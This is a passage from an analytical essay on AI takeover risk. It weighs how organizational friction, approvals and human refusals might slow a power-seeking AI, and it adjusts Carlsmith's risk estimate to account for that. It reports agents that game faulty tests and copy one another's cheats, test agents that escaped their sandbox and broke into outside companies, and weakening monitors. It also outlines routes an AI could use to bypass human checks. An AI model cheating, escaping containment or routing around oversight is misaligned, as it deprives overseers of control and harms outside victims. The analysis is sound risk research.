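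Law-following agents might sometimes refuse more reliably than people. Most of the staff who sent Robodebt letters had never seen the legal advice against the scheme, whereas an agent could check the statute before every letter. But an agent that would have refused to serve Kapp in 1920 might well have served a would-be dictator whom the president had lawfully appointed. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for people may not cover acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale.

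Automation also doesn't help every planner. If a bank replaces its loan officers with software, the software works for the bank and may check applicants more carefully than they did. An AI outside the bank would gain only if the software shared its aims or was easier to fool. Forethought worries about a version of this called *secret loyalty*, in which systems appear to serve an institution while serving someone else, and build the same loyalty into the models they help develop. If systems with the same secret loyalty filled posts at the bank, the council and the grid operator, the analyst would have to count their three approvals as one.

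### Gaps inside AI teams

Replacing people with AIs would remove many refusals, but the AIs might still not do what the principal wants. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI teams also have implementation gaps.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between them. Sometimes a single agent did all the work, and sometimes a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

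The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7, and only about 1 with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so an analyst can't assume that better models will close the gap or widen it.

Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on patients. When they saw it fail, they more often ignored the failure, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. The same thing happens in human offices, as in the Horizon prosecutions.

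Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The teams did about as well as single agents when the manager wrote down what safety required and gave one programmer the authority to change anybody's code. This reform is much easier than most that human organizations manage, because an AI planner could reorganize its AI staff by editing their instructions, without consulting a union or putting anyone's career at risk.

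The loss also affected the safety goal more than the cost goal. The teams let the safety target slip, and their programs cost less because they treated fewer patients. Sloppy work by AI teams would not necessarily prevent a takeover, since much of the harm in the Great Leap Forward occurred despite the control loss.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found something closer to false reporting. The 17 experiments gave programming problems to 20,111 agents. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code failed and only a forbidden trick could pass. In teams that ran on one OpenAI model, 4 percent of agents cheated when the shared record showed only teammates' honest work. When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated.

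Even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours and rose from 11 to 30 percent within three rounds. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may be very different in other work.

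An AI that managed thousands of such agents could receive excellent reports of work that nobody had done properly. The errors would also cluster, because the agents copy one another. AI checkers might not help much, since those that read the same record could make the same mistake.

A careful planner could avoid much of this by choosing its staff well. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But a planner with a criminal purpose would have a harder choice, since a model that reports a faulty test might also report the planner.

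AI staff change what the implementation gap consists of but don't close it. They would probably refuse less often on principle, cause less delay, and make more hidden errors that many agents share. These errors are easier to fix than human reluctance, so the gap should count for less in a forecast for the 2030s than it does today.

### An ally in office

A human stand-in can give an AI a legal identity by signing contracts, and one who holds high office can also give orders. Sitting leaders succeed at seizing power far more often than other plotters, and an AI that advised a president or a minister could gain some of that advantage. Officials would receive the orders from the usual person in the usual form, and wouldn't need to know that the AI had thought of them.

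The ally might never decide to do anything wrong. In their first study, Köbis and colleagues let 597 people earn a few extra cents by misreporting die rolls. About 95 percent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75 percent of those who had to give a machine explicit rules and just 15 percent of those who only had to set a machine's dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. People seem much more willing to cheat when they can leave the method to a machine. A president who asks an AI adviser to "get this past parliament" also leaves the method to a machine, though a president has far more to lose than somebody playing for cents.

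Forethought expects very few people to have access to the most capable systems at first, because companies and governments will restrict anything dangerous. Executives and heads of state may be exempt. They could then get far better advice on strategy, propaganda and the weak points of a constitution than anyone trying to stop them.

Even with an ally in government, the AI would still face some friction, including its dependence on that ally. Suppose the AI in the data centre example has something to hide. In the earlier calculation, it got all twelve approvals 32 percent of the time if each try had a 50 percent chance and 10 percent of failures ended the plan. The ally might be able to waive or order five of them: planning permission, the environmental permit, the grid connection, the water and the safety approval. The AI would get the other seven 51 percent of the time. But if losing the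 ally would end the plan, relying on the ally improves the AI's chances only if the ally is more than 62 percent likely to cooperate to the end.

That standard is hard for a politician to meet. An ally can lose an election, fall ill, change their mind or discover what the AI is doing. The ally's orders can also fail when they are visibly illegal, as Yoon's order to remove lawmakers did. An ally in office is therefore most useful for steps that look like ordinary government business.

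This route and replacing implementers would strengthen each other. A leader whose soldiers might refuse orders could use AI advice to get obedient robots into service, and would then need fewer human supporters. Forethought points out that such a leader could eventually replace even close allies. An AI could likewise replace the leader once the robots obeyed it directly.

### Working online

Required approvals removed most of the superintelligent agent's lead in Luuk's digital simulation. An AI might therefore look for goals it could reach online without approval, such as earning money, copying itself or influencing what people read.

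An AI could sometimes avoid a whole chain of approvals by changing its plan slightly. If it needs computers for only a few months, it can rent them instead of building a data centre, which replaces the twelve approvals with one account at a cloud provider. But the provider still owns the machines and can switch them off, so renting is a good choice if the AI expects nobody to look closely, and a poor one if it needs the machines for years.

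Other goals require taking control of someone else's systems. Forethought considers a coup in which a small group hacks military robots. Armed forces are already vulnerable to cyberattacks, but their current systems are neither autonomous nor numerous enough for hacking alone to bring down a government. Such a coup would become possible only after armed forces had replaced many soldiers with machines. Similarly, an intruder who takes over the computers at a factory or port can do little if people still do the work.

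Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues that AI will probably help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. If writing code costs almost nothing, companies no longer have to choose between fixing bugs and adding features. Even a small charity could afford virtual security staff who install updates and watch for intruders day and night. In the longer term, AI could help prove mathematically that important programs behave as they should.

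Forethought's fear and this hope rest on different assumptions about who has the best AI. If only one group had a much stronger system, it might find many weaknesses before anyone else could repair them, but if everyone had similar systems, defenders would have a good chance of repairing the weaknesses first. An analyst should therefore focus less on how well AI can hack than on how far the best private systems are ahead of those that hospitals, banks and power companies can use.

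Staff could still let an intruder in by mistake, but much of the protection against an AI seeking power online comes from their ability to disconnect equipment by hand.

### Authority handed over by choice

The fourth route, *gradual disempowerment*, needs no plot. The argument is that economies and governments have served people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, institutions would have less reason to serve people's interests. Economic power would shape politics and culture, which would shape the economy in turn, and people could permanently lose their influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

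Francis Fukuyama expects institutions to delegate too much. In *Delegation and Destruction*, published in Persuasion in June 2025, he writes that every organization has to delegate authority but risks losing control when it does, and that no design can maximize both autonomy and central control. It came out before his essay about municipal water systems, in which he raised doubts about what AI can get done.

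In an interview with Walker, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Fukuyama explained why organizations delegate. A lieutenant outside a village knows more about the fighting there than a general a hundred kilometres away, so the German army traditionally leaves as many decisions as possible to junior officers. Toyota let every worker on its assembly line stop production by pulling a cord. Fukuyama thinks the right amount of delegation depends on how capable people are, so economists at America's central bank can safely have a lot of authority, while airport security staff need simple rules.

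By that standard, an organization should give an AI more authority whenever a new model is more capable. The standard works for people partly because an experienced economist usually has professional norms and personal values as well as ability. Stanford CDDRL's *Rethinking Bureaucracy*, a report on one of Fukuyama's talks, mentions that these also guide officials. An AI could have the economist's ability without those norms, and a manager who looked only at results might not notice. When Walker asked him about AI, Fukuyama said the big issue would be whether people delegate life-and-death decisions to machines, and he suspected that "we probably will".

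Both of Fukuyama's essays can be right. A finance minister can block an AI that recommends a water system, but not one that the government has already put in charge of the water budget. Once an AI has been given authority, no one can refuse it at any later step that the authority covers. It also runs almost no risk of exposure, because it has nothing to hide. In the earlier formula, *d* would be close to zero, and the AI could get past almost any obstacle by continuing to try.

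The remaining constraint is mostly the slow adoption that the Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts. Workers who would lose their jobs can resist, and so can customers who want to speak to a person. Slow adoption gives people time to notice what they are giving up, but each handover may look sensible on its own. A hospital that lets an AI schedule its operating rooms has lost very little. If it later lets the AI set budgets and choose suppliers, its managers may find that nobody on staff can still do those jobs.

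This route is probably the hardest for friction to block, since the people who must approve each step are getting something they want. It also gives an AI the least control over the result. Institutions might let an AI schedule operating rooms but keep control of the army, and an AI that wanted more would have to wait or use another route.

### Power, chips and robots

All four routes ultimately depend on machines that need electricity and repairs. Someone has to replace failed transformers, clean cooling systems and deliver spare parts to chip factories. An AI can get a president's signature in an afternoon, but it can get the physical repairs done only by persuading trained technicians to do them.

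Robots could change this, but their abilities may hold them back more than their price. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, including its share of the purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. It also accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. For example, a robot that can't reach a worn bearing in a power station can't replace the person who does, however cheap it is. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could do without people, and their disagreement is mostly about problems of this kind.

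Without people to maintain them, an AI's chips and power supply would fail at different speeds. If 5 percent of its chips broke every year and nobody replaced them, it would still have 60 percent after ten years. An electricity grid without staff might not last a week. Losing the chip factories would therefore stop an AI from growing but might not threaten it for years. Losing the people who run the grid could disable it almost at once, unless it had its own power supply.

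Power workers are in an unusual position because an AI can't run without electricity. The strike against Kapp cut off Berlin's gas and electricity, though he could still carry on by candlelight. But cutting the power would also hurt hospitals and homes, and if the AI ran in five countries, a strike in one would just make it move its work to the others. Forethought adds that AI workers could one day make strikes ineffective, though at power stations this would require capable robots.

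An AI's dependence on people for physical upkeep is likely to outlast the other kinds of friction. This dependence gives the AI a reason to keep people alive, but it does less to stop the AI from ruling them, because most maintenance is routine work that people rarely refuse.

### Signs that a route is opening

Each route would probably leave traces visible to people outside the project. Each trace can also have a harmless cause, so the table includes a possible way to tell the difference.

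| Route | What people might notice | Harmless explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the implementers | One supplier's models fill key posts in many institutions, or one person commands the army's robots | The supplier is the best | Test whether the systems refuse illegal orders from the top |
| An ally in office | A leader has a much stronger AI adviser than parliament or the courts | Military secrecy | See whether officials who ask for reasons get answers |
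| Working online | Operators can't stop payments, power or weapons by hand | Automation is cheaper | Hold a drill in which staff disconnect the system |
| Authority handed over | Reviewers hardly ever overrule the AI | The AI is usually right | Plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch |
| Robots do the upkeep | Power stations run for months with nobody on site | The work is dangerous for people | Find out who makes and fits the spare parts |

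An ordinary company can afford to check whether its reviewers still catch bad decisions. If they overrule one decision in a thousand, that rate alone doesn't show whether the AI is excellent or the reviewers have stopped reading. Managers can test this by secretly inserting a hundred bad decisions into the review queue. If the reviewers catch ninety, they are still a real clearance point. If they catch five, the analyst should treat the step as controlled by the AI, even if the organization's rules require human approval.

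The four routes are unlikely to open independently. If they did, and each had a 20 percent chance of opening within ten years, the chance that at least one would open would be 59 percent. If they all depended on the same advances in AI, that chance could be as low as 20 percent, but if one opened, all four would. The second case is worse than it looks from the lower probability alone, because an AI that met resistance on one route could immediately try another.

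## Counting the same delays among those who must respond

The people who would have to stop a dangerous AI also work in organizations. Somebody must notice a warning sign, convince colleagues that it matters, find a person with the authority to act and get engineers to shut the system down. Any of these steps can stall for the same reasons a building permit does. An analyst who lowers a risk estimate because institutions are slow therefore has to consider whether the delays would hinder the AI more than the people trying to stop it.

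Friction that slows an AI's plan and the human response in the same proportion doesn't change whether people can stop the plan. Suppose the plan takes 60 days, people could first notice it on day 20, and they need 30 days to respond. They have 40 days, so they stop the plan with 10 days to spare. If friction doubles all of these times, they have 80 days and need 60, so they still succeed. If it doubles only their response time, they need 60 days and have 40, so they fail.

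*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that neither has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap doesn't prove that control has become inadequate. Delays are easier to measure, in hours and days, and several incidents in 2026 provide some figures.

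### From a warning sign to a shutdown

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to complete the test. According to a timeline OpenAI later published, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of a shared piece of software. They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Another alert came on 19 July, and a day later OpenAI made the connection and stopped the tests.

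The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, so better detection alone might not have prevented it. Staff had the information but didn't see what it meant, and the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know how important some of it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

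OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered outside organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its search on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day and identified three incidents the next, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed.

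| Step | Who must act | How long it took in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a warning sign | Monitoring software, staff or an outsider | 15 minutes in one OpenAI case, about seven months in one Anthropic case |
| Judge it and order a stop | On-call staff and their managers | Less than a day at Anthropic, 23 days at OpenAI |
| Find and stop every version | Engineers | Nine more days at OpenAI |
| Warn the victims | The company | Same day at OpenAI, three days at Anthropic |
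| Question the company | Prosecutors and legislators | Five weeks to a subpoena, ten to a Senate hearing |

The 15-minute case was a separate incident, which Rein (2026) links to in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*. OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours, so nearly 90 percent of the delay came after the review had begun.

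Shutting down a model also took more than one step. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work with the family of models behind most of the break-in, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

These times come from systems that weren't hiding a plan. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents, and Rein thinks current AI systems are still relatively bad at concealment. That may change. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI are weakening.

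Anthropic also tried some of its new monitors on the old incidents. Monitors that check a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. OpenAI similarly calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, which is an improvement, though someone would still have had to act on the alert.

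### Safety policies and daily practice

An analyst who knows only a company's safety policy will probably expect a faster response than the company can deliver. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company generally checked only a sample of its test records, after the tests had finished. The company had concentrated on securing its own systems and overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the incidents happened.

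Overload explains part of the gap. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks for its models faster than it could check them. Some tasks rewarded cheating or were impossible to solve honestly. Automated monitors flagged many of these, but a person had to judge each flag, and reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms. Anthropic froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems. Lipsky's overloaded officials behaved similarly, though few of them could pause their work for a month to catch up.

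A safeguard can also exist without running everywhere. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they didn't run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The policy statement "our models have filters" would still have been true of the public product during that time.

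Outside reviewers can find such gaps if a company lets them see enough. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version of the report, which included some examples left out of the public version. After seeing these, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough, and much less because of its safeguards. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication but removed nothing from it.

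People can also disagree about whether a warning threshold has been crossed. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it by 15 July. METR again judged the risk low, but its doubt became public sixteen weeks after that date. If it takes that long to determine whether a threshold has been crossed, the threshold can guide next year's policy but can't trigger an emergency response.

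### How fast the law requires a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours and the developer may report to another suitable authority, according to the text on the legal site CounselStack. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

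California's reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, so the law does nothing to speed up discovery, the slowest step. If a company takes seven months to notice a problem, a limit of 72 hours instead of 15 days shortens the total delay by only about 5 percent. If both limits had run from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, the reports would have been due on 23 July and 4 August, after the break-in had ended on 13 July. California's reporting rule also requires the office to review reports but gives it no power to switch a model off.

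Early reports could still protect other companies. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's public disclosure and found three incidents by the following day. But a confidential report wouldn't have had that effect, and California exempts these reports from its public records law. The state will publish only anonymized, combined figures. The first are due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Requiring companies to warn one another would probably speed up responses more than cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to three.

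### Who holds the default

Defenders have advantages that a comparison of delays leaves out. They own the computers, they can call the police, and they may need only one of their efforts to work, whereas the AI has to get past every obstacle. Suppose a response has five steps, each with a 90 percent chance of happening in time. One organization would then have a 59 percent chance of responding in time. If three such organizations could each stop the AI independently, the chance that at least one would respond in time would be 93 percent.

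The 2026 incidents partly support this. One of Anthropic's models uploaded a harmful file to a public software library, and the library's automatic checks removed it after about an hour without Anthropic's help. Hugging Face also discovered the break-in itself and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But 15 computers had already run the file uploaded by Anthropic's model, and two of the organizations that Anthropic's models had entered told the company they hadn't noticed anything. Independence is also hard to achieve if everyone buys the same monitoring software.

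An organization that can shut a system down may still leave it running by default if nobody decides to stop it. OpenAI owned every computer in its test environment on 27 June, but the test continued because nobody ordered it to stop. When a system keeps running while people argue about what to do, it gains more the longer they argue.

Firefighters in London were also following a default rule on 14 June 2017. At 00:54 a resident of Grenfell Tower reported a kitchen fire. The standing advice in such buildings was to stay put, because walls and doors normally keep a fire inside one flat. But the exterior cladding caught fire, and by 01:27 the flames had reached the top of the building. The fire brigade withdrew the advice only at 02:47, and 72 people died. The public inquiry's first report, from 2019, concluded that commanders should have decided between 01:30 and 01:50 to evacuate the tower,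 which would probably have saved lives. They had the authority, but nobody had trained them to recognize when the usual rule no longer applied.

OpenAI has since changed its default so that, after a severe alert, its safety, security and research teams should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

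A rule like this could matter a great deal to an AI that needs repeated approvals from people. In the earlier calculation, only a fifth of the reports led to a shutdown, and 2 percent of refusals ended the plan. If four fifths of the reports led to a shutdown, 8 percent of refusals would end the plan. An AI that needed twelve approvals, with a 50 percent chance on each try, would then succeed 40 percent of the time instead of 79 percent. This assumes that staff follow the rule, but if most alerts are false, they may learn to declare every alert false just before the deadline.

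### Keeping friction where it protects

Some delays protect people by giving them time to notice mistakes. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that inconsistent values and rules have survived partly because institutions were slow. They think that if AI removes the delays, it also removes this margin for error. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't show which delays are worth keeping, and some, such as passport office queues, probably protect nobody.

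One way to choose is to slow down actions that nobody can undo and make stopping fast. A person would have to approve releasing a model's files, deleting backups or using a weapon, while any engineer on duty could pause a system without asking a manager. Toyota's cord followed the same logic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. After its incidents, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a suspected escape before it happens, ends the task and only then alerts a person.

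Human approval is practical if it covers few actions. Suppose an AI takes 10,000 actions a day and each review takes 15 minutes. If only irreversible actions need approval and they make up 1 percent of the total, three or four full-time reviewers could handle them. Reviewing everything would take more than 300 people, and they would soon start approving actions without reading them.

It is hard to decide in advance what belongs in that 1 percent. An AI can take steps that people could each reverse, such as renting a computer, hiring a contractor and opening an account, and still end up with something that nobody can easily take away. Gradual disempowerment may never involve an obviously irreversible act. A sign-off rule would therefore work better against sudden steps than slow ones, unless somebody also reviewed their combined effect from time to time.

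Fast shutdown also has drawbacks. If a monitor raises 20 severe alerts a week, 19 of them false, and each pause lasts four hours, the company loses 76 hours of work to false alarms for every real problem it catches. Actual pauses have lasted much longer. Anthropic stopped its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model. A competitor that didn't pause would have gained that time, so companies have a reason to loosen rules that require pauses unless their rivals follow them too. If shutdown is easy to trigger, someone could also forge a warning to shut down a service that thousands of people need.

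Tests are relatively easy to pause because few outsiders depend on them. If a hospital lets an AI schedule its operations, a shutdown could leave surgeons without a list of patients. To prevent that, the hospital would have to keep staff who can schedule by hand and let them practise, although it bought the AI partly to save their wages. The more jobs it gives the AI, the more such staff it needs, and the more reluctant its managers will be to shut the AI down over an alert that might be false.

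## Adjusting an estimate of catastrophic risk

To work out how much friction should lower a risk estimate, an analyst needs to see the estimate's parts. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the risk into six steps and gives each a probability. The figures date from 2021, and Carlsmith soon raised the total, but the six steps still show where to account for friction.

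### Carlsmith's six steps

All six steps have to happen by 2070. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all the steps happen.

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far | Why it might not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% | Progress may be slower |
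| 2. They have strong reasons to build it | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialized systems may do the same work |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training may remove most power-seeking |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller incidents may make people act first |
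| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | People may still contain it |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% | The AI might create a good future anyway |

The third step is especially hard to judge. Carlsmith thinks it would be very difficult to build a system that never seeks power in any situation. But developers may only need one that doesn't seek power in the situations it actually meets, and they can partly control those.

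Carlsmith calls the total "highly-unstable". His best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and the most optimistic and pessimistic inputs he tried gave about 1 and 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent, without publishing new figures for the six steps. He warns that people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower result. As a check, he reduced the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admits this check was weak because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

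Organizational friction matters mainly at the fifth step, because running things takes more cooperation than damaging them. The damage in the fourth step is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial". He notes that an AI might need to hide its activities from governments and banks, and would find automated factories easier to control than ones that need workers.

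Friction also has some effect on the fourth step. An AI that expects people to refuse or report it may behave well for now, which makes a damaging attempt less likely. But if it tries later, when it has a better chance, the fifth probability rises. An analyst who lowers the fourth probability because friction deters an AI should check whether the AI has given up or is just waiting.

The fifth step is also where forecasters disagree most with Carlsmith. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports estimates from superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. Their median answers, multiplied together, imply a 10 percent chance of the trillion-dollar damage, close to Carlsmith's 14 percent. But they imply only a 0.5 percent chance of disempowerment, so their fifth probability is about 5 percent, an eighth of his. These figures don't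 show whether the superforecasters were thinking of friction or of something else, such as a strong reaction from governments.

### Dividing the fifth step by route

The adjustment below is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its inputs. Suppose that Carlsmith's 40 percent ignores friction, and that friction cuts an AI's chance of success to a quarter on routes through organizations but doesn't change it on bypass routes. The earlier exposure formula gives about that chance for a plan that needs twelve approvals, if each try has a 50 percent chance of approval and 12 percent of refusals end the plan.

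If routes through organizations and routes that bypass them each account for half of the 40 percent, the share from organizational routes falls from 20 percent to 5 percent and the share from bypass routes stays at 20 percent. This lowers the fifth probability to 25 percent and the total from 5.1 percent to 3.2 percent.

| Share of the probability that runs through organizations | Fifth probability after the adjustment | Total risk | Total risk if friction blocked those routes completely |
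|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 25% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 13% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

Organizational friction can lower the estimate only for routes to catastrophe that depend on human organizations. If 90 percent of the probability lies on routes that bypass them, even perfect obstruction lowers a 5 percent estimate only to 4.5 percent. An analyst should therefore spend more time estimating the share of probability on bypass routes than estimating how obstructive organizations are.

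The same reasoning can test a sceptic's estimate. Suppose a sceptic lowers the fifth probability from 40 percent to 5 percent because of friction alone. Then at most an eighth of the original probability can come from routes that bypass friction, even if friction always stops the AI on every other route. That may be right, but it is a strong claim about robots, allies in office and voluntary delegation, and knowing only how slow permits are does not justify it.

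To estimate the share, the analyst can check each marked scenario for a step that depends on a person who could refuse and whom the AI couldn't replace. A scenario with no such step belongs on the bypass side, even if it involves many clerks. The analyst then has to weight each scenario by how likely it is to succeed if nobody obstructs it, without giving extra weight to length or detail.

A simple split also assumes that an AI stays on the route it started with. In the half-and-half example, friction removes 15 percentage points from the organizational routes. If an AI that met resistance could switch routes and still succeed in a third of those cases, the analyst would add back 5 points. The fifth probability would then be 30 percent and the total 3.9 percent. Switching is harder if the failed attempt exposed the AI, so the analyst shouldn't restore all 15 points.

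All these changes are small compared with Carlsmith's own uncertainty. A fall from 5.1 to 3.2 percent is well within the range over which his best guess varied with his mood. The adjustment is still worth making because it shows which belief about institutions lowers the estimate.

### Calculating delay separately

A delay protects people only if they use the extra time. If they have a fixed chance *h* of stopping the plan each month, it survives *m* months with probability (1−*h*)*ᵐ*.

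| Chance of being stopped each month | Six-month plan survives | One-year plan survives | Three-year plan survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 89% | 70% |
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 16% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 2% |

If a plan has a 5 percent chance of being stopped each month, friction that stretches it from six months to three years cuts its chance of survival by nearly four fifths. At 1 percent a month, the same delay cuts it by about a quarter. When institutions hand over authority willingly, hardly anyone is trying to stop the process, so it could take twenty years with little reduction in its chance of success.

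The monthly chance of stopping a plan also depends on how quickly defenders can fix their own problems. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks AI companies' security is too weak to prevent theft. If a company slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. Christiano thinks fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Until then, companies might be reluctant to stop a suspicious project. Suppose the monthly chance is 1 percent for the first nine months and 5 percent after that. A six-month plan would then survive 94 percent of the time and a three-year plan 23 percent.

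The half-and-half example can also include delay. Suppose Carlsmith's 40 percent assumed that plans take six months, and that friction stretches the organizational ones to three years as well as cutting their chance of success to a quarter of what it was. With a 5 percent chance of being stopped each month, the total risk falls only from 3.2 percent to 2.7 percent, and nearly all of what remains comes from the bypass routes.

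Some bypass routes are slow too. Armies need years to buy robots, and defenders can use those years. The analyst should therefore estimate how long each route takes rather than assume it is quick.

### Four errors

The easiest mistake is to count friction twice. Carlsmith's 40 percent already includes some, since his report discusses secrecy, human labour and manufacturing time. Suppose he would have said 60 percent for an AI that met no friction. The half-and-half adjustment would reduce that to 37.5 percent, close to the figure he gave, so his estimate would need almost no correction. Analysts who can't say what the estimate would have been without friction have probably made this mistake. It can also happen with a single obstacle. If a rejected permit delays the AI by three months, analysts should count it as a delay or as a refusal that might end the plan, but they shouldn't count its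 full effect under both.

Another mistake is to hold friction constant while institutions automate. An analyst might decide in 2026 that 90 percent of the probability comes from scenarios that depend on human organizations, and use that share for every year to 2070. If companies, ministries and armies replace most of their staff, the share could fall to 10 percent, and the adjusted total would be 4.8 percent instead of 1.7. A single discount applied to several decades is a sign of this error. Separate discounts for the next three years, the 2030s and the period after that, for example, would avoid it, although the later ones would be little more than guesses.

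A failed attempt to take power can still do great damage, though some analysts treat it as harmless. The Great Leap Forward, for example, failed and still killed millions. In Carlsmith's figures, the chance of trillion-dollar damage is about 13.5 percent, made up of a 5.4 percent chance that the damage leads to disempowerment and an 8.1 percent chance that people regain control. If friction lowers the chance that such damage leads to disempowerment from 40 to 25 percent, the overall chance of disempowerment falls to 3.4 percent, but the chance of damage without disempowerment rises to 10.1 percent. The total chance of damage doesn't change. An estimate whose only outcomes are "takeover" and "no takeover" leaves out the damage from failed attempts.

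A failed attempt might also make later ones less likely. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, and a frightening AI incident could similarly lead to bans. But he also mentions that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments still haven't solved climate change. Even when people respond, they may fix the wrong thing. For example, developers who penalize a model for lying may teach it to tell only lies they can't detect.

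The last error is to infer that AI will be safe over the next decade from what it gets wrong this year, such as Luna's lost rota. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown, among other things. METR likewise judged the risk from Anthropic's models low mainly because the models weren't capable enough. These findings support a low estimate for the next few months, but they provide little evidence about the risk in 2035.

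Fewer incidents wouldn't necessarily be reassuring either. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which attempts people would notice, so people could catch fewer attempts even as the danger rises.

### What current estimates assume

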